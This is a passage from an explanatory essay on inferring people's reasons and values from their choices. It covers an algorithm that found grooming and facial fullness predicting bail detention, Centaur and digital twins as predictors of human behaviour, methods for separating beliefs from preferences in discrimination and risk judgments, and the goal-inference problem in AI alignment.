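So they made artificial pairs. They first trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces synthetic mug shots and a second classifies images as real or synthetic. Training the two against each other makes the synthetic faces realistic. A program then changed one of these faces in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the predicted chance of detention while keeping the face realistic. It could also change a face to lower the predicted chance. In one example, the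 predicted chance ranged from 13% to 41% across the morphs, and the faces at the two ends still looked like photographs of similar men.

The researchers had other people interpret the pairs, in case they themselves saw what they hoped to see. They first checked the procedure on age, a feature that everyone understands, by morphing faces to look older. People who were not told how the faces differed picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

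They then showed 54 people 50 pairs of faces each, morphed to differ in predicted chance of detention, and asked which face had the higher chance. The participants got feedback and a small payment for each correct answer. They began close to guessing and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the man was, using words such as "scruffy" and "cleaner". A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of detention, and judges had also detained them less often.

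To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan retrained the algorithm on pairs of detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and made new morphs. This time about 22% of the descriptions mentioned a wider, rounder or fuller face, which they called *heavy-faced*. Judges released heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between defendants in the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 percentage points for heavy-facedness.

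Together, the two features account for only 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions. Even with all the familiar features added, they explain only 27% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, so most of what the algorithm was responding to is still unidentified. This method may never identify some of the rest, because it depends on people recognising the difference and having a word for it.

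### Did anyone in the courts know?

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff talked about criminal records and about judges misunderstanding the law and failing to appreciate defendants' social circumstances. Apart from race, nobody mentioned appearance. The researchers then showed them pairs of real mug shots, collected 360 predictions and asked which aspects of appearance mattered. A few people now mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but other features came up far more often.

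The staff's predictions from the photographs were about as accurate as the algorithm's. Together, the two sets of predictions explained about twice as much of the variation as either did alone, which suggests that the staff and the algorithm used largely different information. This is decent evidence that the two features were not common knowledge among people who work with judges, though 15 is a small sample. Nobody asked the judges themselves, so the result is not evidence about what they knew.

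### A cause, or a companion of the cause?

The judges could read the police account of the arrest and hear from lawyers, prosecutors and sometimes relatives, none of which was in the data. A man arrested after a fight or a week of sleeping outdoors will probably look dishevelled in his mug shot, and the police report may tell the judge about the fight. Grooming would then predict detention even if the judge ignored the man's appearance.

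The study counts defendants as released if they went free without having to pay or if they posted cash bail within three days. A defendant who could not raise the money therefore counts as detained. If better-groomed defendants tend to have more money, or relatives with money, some of the difference could also come from their ability to pay bail, which has almost nothing to do with the judge's thinking.

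Ludwig and Mullainathan tested several rival explanations of this kind and found that the two features still predicted detention after controlling for drug charges and for how poor, mentally unwell or baby-faced the defendants looked. But strangers rated poverty and mental health from the same mug shots, so these tests don't directly control for whether defendants were poor or mentally unwell. When the other measured features are held equal, the drop in detention for each point on the grooming scale halves, from 2.0 to 1.0 percentage points, and falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The estimate for heavy-facedness barely changes, from 2.3 to 2.2.

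Their best evidence for causation comes from an experiment. They morphed synthetic mug shots at random to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, attached randomly chosen charges and criminal records, and asked online participants which defendant they would detain. Participants more often chose defendants who looked less groomed or thinner-faced. Because of the random assignment, police reports, bail money and anything a defendant might have said can't explain the difference, so the change in appearance must have caused it. The cause may not have been grooming itself, since a morph can alter other aspects of a face at the same time. The participants also weren't judges, and they made their choices without a hearing and without sending anyone to jail.

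On this evidence, both features are plausible causes of judges' decisions, and the statistical case is stronger for heavy-facedness. But either feature could merely be correlated with something else the judge saw or heard that influenced the decision. Even if an untidy beard were proven to affect decisions, it would still be unclear whether the judge believed it was a sign of risk or simply disliked it.

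Only an experiment in real hearings could settle the causal question. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest, among other designs, changing defendants' grooming before they go to court. A court could offer a shave, a haircut and a clean shirt to a randomly chosen half of the defendants and compare the judges' orders, ignoring whether defendants manage to pay bail. But a tidier defendant might also speak more confidently, so a difference in the orders would not prove that the judges were responding to his looks. Where defendants appear by video, software could instead alter the image at random without the defendant's knowledge. This would isolate the effect of appearance, and it is the only practical way to vary how heavy a face looks, but the researchers concede that it would probably be in a legal grey area.

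Either experiment would give an average for the county's judges, some of whom might not care about grooming. Finding out whether grooming sways one judge would take far more hearings. If grooming caused the whole 5.5-point gap, an experiment would need about 1,900 of that judge's cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

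## How well current AI predicts individuals, and whether prediction explains them

An observer who already knows a lot about other people needs fewer answers from the rater. Language models get much of this knowledge from text people wrote, and researchers can add more by training them on records of people's choices.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur is the best-known model of this kind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Llama (continued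 its training) on this collection. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an added set, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict each human response from everything earlier in the transcript.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by its average −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person actually made. Lower is better, and a fifty-fifty guess between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised models from the psychological literature 0.56. A model that always gave the actual response a probability of 64% would score 0.44. The equivalent probabilities are 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but it could in principle pick up a participant's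 habits from the earlier part of the transcript, whereas each specialised model used the same parameters for everybody.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One was a new version of the *two-step task*. In the version Centaur was trained on, a player chooses between two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Centaur still predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets instead (its error was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model). In a gambling game with three options, its error was 0.42 against 0.98, although the specialised model's parameters came from a game with two. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data entirely, Centaur's error was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama.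 That is equivalent to giving people's actual responses a probability of 19% instead of 15%, so most of their behaviour on these problems remained unpredicted.

### Behaviour without cognition

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". A theory of the mind proposes mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce that pattern as readily as a human one. If Centaur had predicted poorly, that wouldn't have shown which claim about the mind was wrong, because the model contains none.

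This objection is about the training method, so it may still hold even though the finished model is tuned to people. In Binz and colleagues' study, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's moves with only 35%. The same training on the artificial agent's moves might have produced a model tuned to that agent.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn of an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a system works as humans do because it matches human performance. They checked Centaur against four features that theories of human learning attribute to people playing the two-step task: people adjust their estimates after each reward, can plan using their knowledge of where each rocket tends to go, remember their first choice until the outcome arrives, and hold only a few items in memory.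 Da Pelo and colleagues credit Centaur with only one of these, keeping the earlier choice available.

Their claim that Centaur doesn't learn during the game because its parameters stay fixed is open to dispute, since a network with fixed parameters can still respond differently as the transcript grows. To find out whether Centaur's intermediate calculations resemble human learning, researchers would need white-box access to people as well as to Centaur, and they mostly lack it for people.

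Da Pelo and colleagues also gave information about the game's rewards to five general-purpose language models that had not been fine-tuned on human choices. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur had. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate each probability by asking a model for the same choice 150 times, and they present it as only descriptive. Still, if models with such different training fit the choices about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that Centaur in particular has captured how people play.

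### Using a predictor to find an explanation

Binz and colleagues' best defence is that a good predictor can help researchers find explanations, even if it isn't itself an explanation. They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively or negatively.

1. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.
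2. They turned this into a formula. It fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur, by 181.7 to 72.5 on a measure where lower is better (the Akaike information criterion, which also penalises extra parameters).
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.
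4. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting ratings and following the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a person can read it.

The researchers used Centaur to find where their explanation was failing, which they could not have learned from the formula's overall score. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly used their mug-shot algorithm to find something people could understand.

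It is less clear that they found the participants' actual procedure. They conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than weighing all the ratings. But their equations write both strategies as weighted sums, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 for counting and 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ for following the best expert. If the final formula averages these weights, the result is another set of weights, so someone who weighed all four ratings that way would make the same choices. The formula may be paramorphic, like the one that fitted both Ann and Beth.

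Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, suggest using a model like Centaur more modestly, to estimate the *noise ceiling*, the best score that any theory could reach given that people are partly inconsistent. If a theory already reaches that ceiling, its remaining errors are not evidence against it.

Such an estimate is useful only if the model relies on the same information as the participants. Earlier critics reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the record of past choices. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and masked the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received. Masking removed 75.7% of the models' gains from training and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone could not account for their success.

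Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Eight of their models differed by only 0.028 on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on new ones, where the larger models did better. The models may therefore be close to the noise ceiling on familiar experiments, although the training method could also be limiting them. There was no sign of a ceiling on new experiments.

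*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, February 2026) shows how badly Centaur can do on an unfamiliar task. The task is a game with four buttons. One of them, the special button, shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is special. If button A shows red on the first press, the probability that it is special rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it shows green on the next press, the probability falls to about 11%. The best strategy, always pressing the available button that is most likely to be special, wins 67.8% of games.

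People won about 61% of the time. They lost only 1.5 percentage points through their choice of which buttons to press, but 5.8 points by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. Language models that reasoned at length, including GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b, lost more through their choice of buttons (5.1 points on average) than through their conclusions (2.9). The best of these models won about as often as people did, so counting wins would not have revealed the difference.

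Centaur models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of memory and decision-making to every player, and the fits showed that the Centaur models had poor memory and made little use of the evidence, far from the human pattern. The models had to play the game themselves rather than predict a person's next choice. Centaur had also played for itself in an earlier test by Binz and colleagues, where it scored about as well as people in a two-option gambling game from its training data. Whatever it had learned about human strategy did not carry over to the new game.

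### Copies of particular people

Centaur learned from thousands of people but has data from only one experimental session for each. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given a lot of information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. A digital twin is closer to what an observer of the rater would want.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm, and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

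Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
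| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to facts such as age, sex, income and party thus barely improved the twins' accuracy. It did improve the correlation, so the twins were a little better at predicting who would score higher. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. If two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of twins are one point off on every answer, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

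### Why other twins score higher

Earlier twins appear much more accurate. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes twins of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people matched their own two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers the twins got right. If people repeated 80% of their answers and their twins got 68% right, the ratio would be 85%.

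Some of the improvement over demographics was real. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the ratio on a large American survey was 0.83 for twins based on interviews alone and 0.74 for twins based on demographics. On economic games, the interview study's ratio was only 0.66. Peng and colleagues add that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

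The interview study also reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated this across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. In this example, two people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and one generic twin stands in for both.

| Statement | Carla | Dan | Generic twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters | 7 | 6 | 7 |
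| I enjoy parties | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Stealing is fine | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Across the three statements, the twin's answers correlate at 0.98 with Carla's and 0.96 with Dan's, and its average accuracy is 0.89. But it gives the same answer about parties for both, so it doesn't show that Carla likes them more than Dan does. A high correlation across questions can come entirely from matching what most people think.

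Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both correlations for the same twins. The correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, but most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

### Limits of the models and limits of the data

A correlation of 0.2 could be low because people are inconsistent, because 500 answers don't contain the necessary information or because the models use that information badly. Inconsistency can't be the main reason. If people's answers to a question correlate at 0.64 with their own answers two weeks later, a twin that perfectly captured everyone's stable tendencies could still reach 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Inconsistency alone would cap the correlation at 0.2 only if people's two sets of answers correlated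 at 0.04. The people behind these twins answered the original questions far more consistently than that. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that earlier twins from the same data were 71.7% accurate, which was 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. People's own accuracy was therefore about 82%.

There is good evidence that the models are at fault. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying. They also tended to answer factual questions more accurately and choose more rationally than those people. They strongly favoured default options in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes,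 but this is weaker evidence of a fault, because when the available information supports a correlation of only 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary a fifth as much as the real answers.

Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original answers. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. The models may all have the same weakness, or answers to personality tests may not help much in predicting whether someone would share a particular news article.

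How well twins predict people seems to depend a great deal on what the data cover. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. With the open models Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590. The twins had received other answers from the same survey, and someone's job and household are good clues to the rest of their circumstances, so the held-back questions were probably easier to predict than the outcomes of 19 new studies.

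In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not systematically reduce the error. They did worst on people with unusually high or low scores, for whom a digital twin would be most useful. But when the researchers supplied the person's actual personality scores, GPT-4 could turn them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. For those traits, its difficulty was mainly in inferring personality from the posts. A more capable model might be able to do this if the posts contain enough information.

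Newer models will not necessarily predict people better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on data from 208,021 people. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, improved from one generation to the next. But the further training that turns them into helpful assistants made them worse at predicting people, and in the Qwen family this loss grew with each generation. Adding a participant's age, education, diagnoses or questionnaire answers made practically no difference to predictions for that person, although the transcripts already included their earlier choices.

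Zhang and Ma's results show some signs of progress. They tested whether their twins reproduced 16 effects that researchers had found in the human sample, many of them well-known biases. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and the five other models reproduced between 5 and 7. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their figures do not set an upper limit on what AI can predict about a person. The newest models they included were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

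### The same verdict with different motives

A model that gives the right answers may still associate them with the wrong reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's moral character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b the same questions.

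The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character. In the smaller group, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud, and every model also rated it higher, by 0.62 to 2.61 points. But people did not think the doctor who reported the fraud was more motivated by a wish to help others (a change of −0.01), while every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated that doctor 0.66 points more hostile towards colleagues, while the models' hostility ratings changed only slightly or inconsistently, from −0.38 to +0.49.

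People judged a doctor who seemed hostile to be less moral too. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. An observer who used one of those four models to predict verdicts on whistleblowers might do well except in cases where the verdict depended on spite.

The researchers found the mismatch only because they asked about motives as well as character. Asking more questions can therefore help distinguish some explanations that fit a single verdict equally well, but the answers don't necessarily show what caused the verdict. People and models rated the doctor's motives and character together, so Wu and Dreher cannot tell whether anyone first saw hostility and then thought less of the doctor, or first disliked the doctor and then attributed a hostile motive.

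## Separating beliefs from preferences

Even a yes-or-no verdict can combine a belief about an answer with a view about which errors are worse. Suppose the company now asks its raters to flag dangerous medical answers. A rater can miss a dangerous answer or raise a false alarm about a safe one. If she gives the answer a probability p of being dangerous, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). She does better to flag it when the first figure is larger, which is when

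odds that it is dangerous × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm) > 1

The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1/4. Three raters look at the same answer:

| Rater | Probability of danger | Odds | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 0.2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Farah | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grace | 0.8 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Erin doubts the answer is dangerous but thinks a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm. Grace is fairly sure it is dangerous but hates false alarms. All three are exactly at the threshold.

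More evidence doesn't separate the raters as long as they agree on how strong each piece is, because their products stay equal and they keep making the same choices. Suppose they all read a case report that was three times as likely to appear if the answer is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the report triples everyone's odds, to 3/4, 3 and 12. The products all become 3, and all three raters flag the answer. If a reassuring report instead halved the original odds, every product would fall to 1/2 and nobody would flag the answer.

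They would disagree if someone they trusted told them that exactly half of all answers like this one are dangerous. They would replace their odds with that figure instead of multiplying their odds by it. Erin's product would become 4 and Grace's 1/4, so Erin would flag the answer and Grace would not. An AI system that had learned only from their matching verdicts could not have predicted this disagreement.

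### Why more choices may not help

The raters illustrate a general result. In expected utility theory, a person values an option by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what she would get in that state, and adding up the results:

p(s₁)·u(x₁, s₁) + p(s₂)·u(x₂, s₂) + …

The utility u here is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same outcome x can be worth more in one state than in another. Multiplying the probability of one state by 4 and dividing every utility in that state by 4 leaves each product of probability and utility the same. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total fixes this without changing which option is best. The person would therefore make the same choice in every case. Farah's odds of danger are 4 times Erin's, and a miss is a quarter as bad for her, so the two always choose alike.

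An observer could avoid this problem by finding a reward worth the same to the rater in every state. Money is the usual candidate. The observer offers her a choice between $10 if a panel of pharmacologists later finds the answer dangerous and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning $10. If she is indifferent when the ticket's chance is 20%, she believes the answer has a 20% chance of being dangerous. This side bet would tell Erin, Farah and Grace apart, provided that $10 means as much to them if the answer is dangerous as if it is safe.

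That condition can fail badly. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) explains how, using a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to the statistician Leonard Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A dollar that he receives only if she lives is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar that he receives only if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He will therefore bet as if she had a two-thirds chance of surviving, and nothing in his bets will look odd.

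Some kinds of state-dependence show up in behaviour. If Mr Smith would become more cautious with money as a widower, the odds he accepted would vary with the size of the prize, and the observer could see that something was wrong. But Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. The observer might have to ask Mr Smith about these and trust his answers.

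A $10 bet seems fairly safe for a rater with no stake in the drug. A rater who could lose her job over a missed danger is more like Mr Smith, because the money might matter more to her if the outcome she is betting on happens.

### Fair, or afraid of a refusal?

Economists have the same problem when they infer what people want from what they choose. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offers for six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how they expect the other player to respond. With $10 to split, the offers are:

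| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Proposer wants only their own money | Proposer cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six offer $5, and two of those four are selfish players who think a lower offer would be too risky.

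To separate beliefs from preferences, researchers usually assumed that people's expectations are correct, which left only their preferences to infer. Manski thought this assumption was usually far too optimistic. It requires a teenager deciding whether to go to college to know how much a degree will add to her earnings, which labour economists with far more data still disagree about. The assumption can also badly mislead researchers. If young people ignore their own ability when forecasting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they account for it may conclude that they don't care about the financial return at all.

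Manski therefore proposed asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. If Erin says the chance of danger is 20% and her choices show that she is at the threshold, her cost ratio must be 4. This works only if she has such a probability, reports it honestly and acts on it. Manski had some doubts about the first condition, and suggested letting people give a range when a single number would be too precise. An answer of "between 20% and 50%" would put her cost ratio between 1 and 4, which is still much more informative than her choice alone.

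### Prejudice or a mistaken belief

Separating beliefs from preferences matters in research on discrimination, where economists usually distinguish employers who dislike a group from employers who correctly believe that its members are less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add a third type, employers who hold this belief mistakenly. Of the 105 papers they reviewed, 49 tested whether discrimination came from preferences or beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

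In their model, an employer sees a worker's test score, combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the worker's group, and hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a certain bar. With one set of numbers from the paper, expected productivity is 0.2 × the group's average + 0.8 × the score. The employer believes that group M averages 5 and sets its bar at 6, so a worker from group M needs a score of 6.25. Workers from group F need 6.75, and any of these employers would treat them that way:

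| Believed average for group F | Bar for group F | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.75 |

The first employer thinks the groups are equally productive but demands more from group F. The last holds everyone to the same standard but believes group F is less productive. Bohren and colleagues call the full set of these combinations of beliefs and standards an *isodiscrimination curve*, because every point on it produces the same discrimination. If group F really averages 4.5, a researcher who assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate will put all three employers in the middle row. The last employer will look prejudiced, although the difference in treatment comes entirely from a false belief.

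One remedy is to give employers more evidence of the same kind. If they see the average of four such tests, the weight on the group's average falls from 1/5 to 1/17. The extra half point that group F needed then falls to about 0.43 for the first employer but to 0.13 for the last. Extra evidence works here, though it couldn't separate the three raters, because an employer who knew exactly how productive a worker was could still hold that worker to a higher bar, whereas the raters would all agree once they knew whether the answer was dangerous. Adding a different kind of evidence to the test score, such as the worker's education, would not work, because the employer might trust the two signals differently for each group.

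Bohren and colleagues tried two other remedies in an experiment. They had 577 people act as employers and make wage offers to workers who had answered 50 maths questions. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each correct answer. On average, employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than American workers, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly. If the employers' beliefs were accurate, this gap would imply prejudice against Americans. But when the researchers asked about those beliefs, the employers said they thought the Indian workers had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, a mistake more than large enough to explain the wage gap.

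Since the employers stated their beliefs after making the offers, they could have made up the beliefs to justify the offers. The researchers paid half of the employers for accuracy, and this barely changed the answers. That makes deliberate invention less likely, but it doesn't rule out that the employers sincerely believed their own rationalisations.

The researchers then told employers how each group had really performed and asked for more offers. The Indian workers' advantage fell by half, but the gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done on this test. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if employers had corrected their beliefs, but we can attribute them to beliefs only if the information changed nothing else. It could also have made employers pay more attention to group membership, or hinted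 at what the researchers wanted. The remaining half of the Indian workers' advantage is hard to interpret because Bohren and colleagues didn't measure beliefs again. Some employers may have preferred Indian workers, and others may not have believed the figures.

### Watching decisions at known odds

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that when an observer already knows the probabilities a person is using, hard cases reveal more about the person's preferences than clear ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test had come back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about anyone's values. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how someone weighs public health against personal freedom.

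The same approach works on the raters. Tell them that 30% of a certain kind of answer is dangerous, and only Erin will flag it. At 60% Farah joins her, and at 90% so does Grace. Each rater switches at a probability equal to the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, which is 0.2 for Erin, 0.5 for Farah and 0.8 for Grace. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is at most

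ln(2/δ) ÷ (d × ε)

where ε is the acceptable error in the switching point, δ is the acceptable risk of missing that target, and d measures how common cases near the switching point are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d is 1, and 74 decisions will locate a rater's switching point to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If such cases are ten times rarer, the figure is 738. If every case is certain, d is 0 and no number of decisions is enough.

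The theorem assumes that the observer and the decision-maker both know the correct probabilities. But the three raters disagreed about exactly that. If the true chance of danger in the original answer was 50%, an observer who assumed that they all knew this would give all three of them Farah's cost ratio. Laidlaw and Russell can relax the assumption somewhat. For example, they can allow for a doctor who diagnoses heart attacks from blood pressure and heart rate alone, but the observer has to start with a suitable list of the shortcuts the doctor might be taking. (Systematic irrationality in general is a harder problem.)

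### Catching a judge's mistakes

In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based on how likely they are to miss their court dates. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows when a judge's decisions can reveal that she misjudges this risk, without anyone asking her to estimate it.

The judge has some good defences. She may be more reluctant to jail some defendants than others, and she may have learned things in the courtroom that the records leave out. Nobody can observe whether the defendants she jailed would have come to court. Rambachan proves that some combination of values and private knowledge will justify any decisions she makes if every recorded characteristic may affect how much she minds each kind of error, or if there is no known limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court.

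To detect a mistake, researchers therefore have to assume that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect her estimate of the risk but not how much she minds being wrong. They also need an upper limit on the risk posed by the people she jailed. They can get this limit from more lenient judges, because the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 young defendants with clean records and releases 90, of whom 9 miss court. At most, the other 10 would all have missed court too, for a total of 19. A strict judge sees a similar hundred and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court, so at most 13 of the 40 she jailed (32.5%) would have missed court. Suppose she also releases some young defendants with bad records, and 45% of them miss court. If she had judged risk accurately and jailed everyone above a fixed threshold, no group she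 released could have been riskier on average than a group she jailed, whatever private information she had. So she either misjudged risk or did not apply a fixed threshold.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. They found that at least 20% of the judges (five) made systematic prediction mistakes, a figure that rose to as much as 32% depending on whether they let a defendant's race, age or type of charge affect the judges' values. It was at least 64% when they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. Where the data were informative, the judges who failed the test had underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All 25 judges passed when the test covered only defendants in the middle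 of the risk range.

These figures are minimums, because a judge whose beliefs are wrong will still pass if some permitted set of values would lead to the same decisions. But a judge can also fail without making a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig use the example of family circumstances, which aren't in the records. If a judge is reluctant to jail people with certain family ties, and those people are also more likely to miss court, her leniency could look like a misjudgement of risk. The test also wouldn't help with the untidy defendants in the mug-shot study. Researchers would first have to assume that a judge's reaction to an untidy beard came only from a belief about risk, which is what they would be trying to find out.

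## Separating what a person values from the mistakes they make

To detect when judges misjudged risk, Rambachan first had to assume which facts about a defendant might affect a judge's values. Even complete data about behaviour may not remove the need for such assumptions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed a problem in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. The observer must work out, at least roughly, what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because a real observer would also have to learn the table, but he thought even the easy version was wide open.

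The table is the rater's whole policy. An AI that copied it would pick the longer ibuprofen answer and lean towards the second option whenever she would. This is imitation, and it is good enough for tasks that people already do well. To do better than she does, the AI has to depart from her policy somewhere, and the table doesn't show where. To work out what to do differently, the AI needs an *error model*, an account of how her choices fall short of what she wants.

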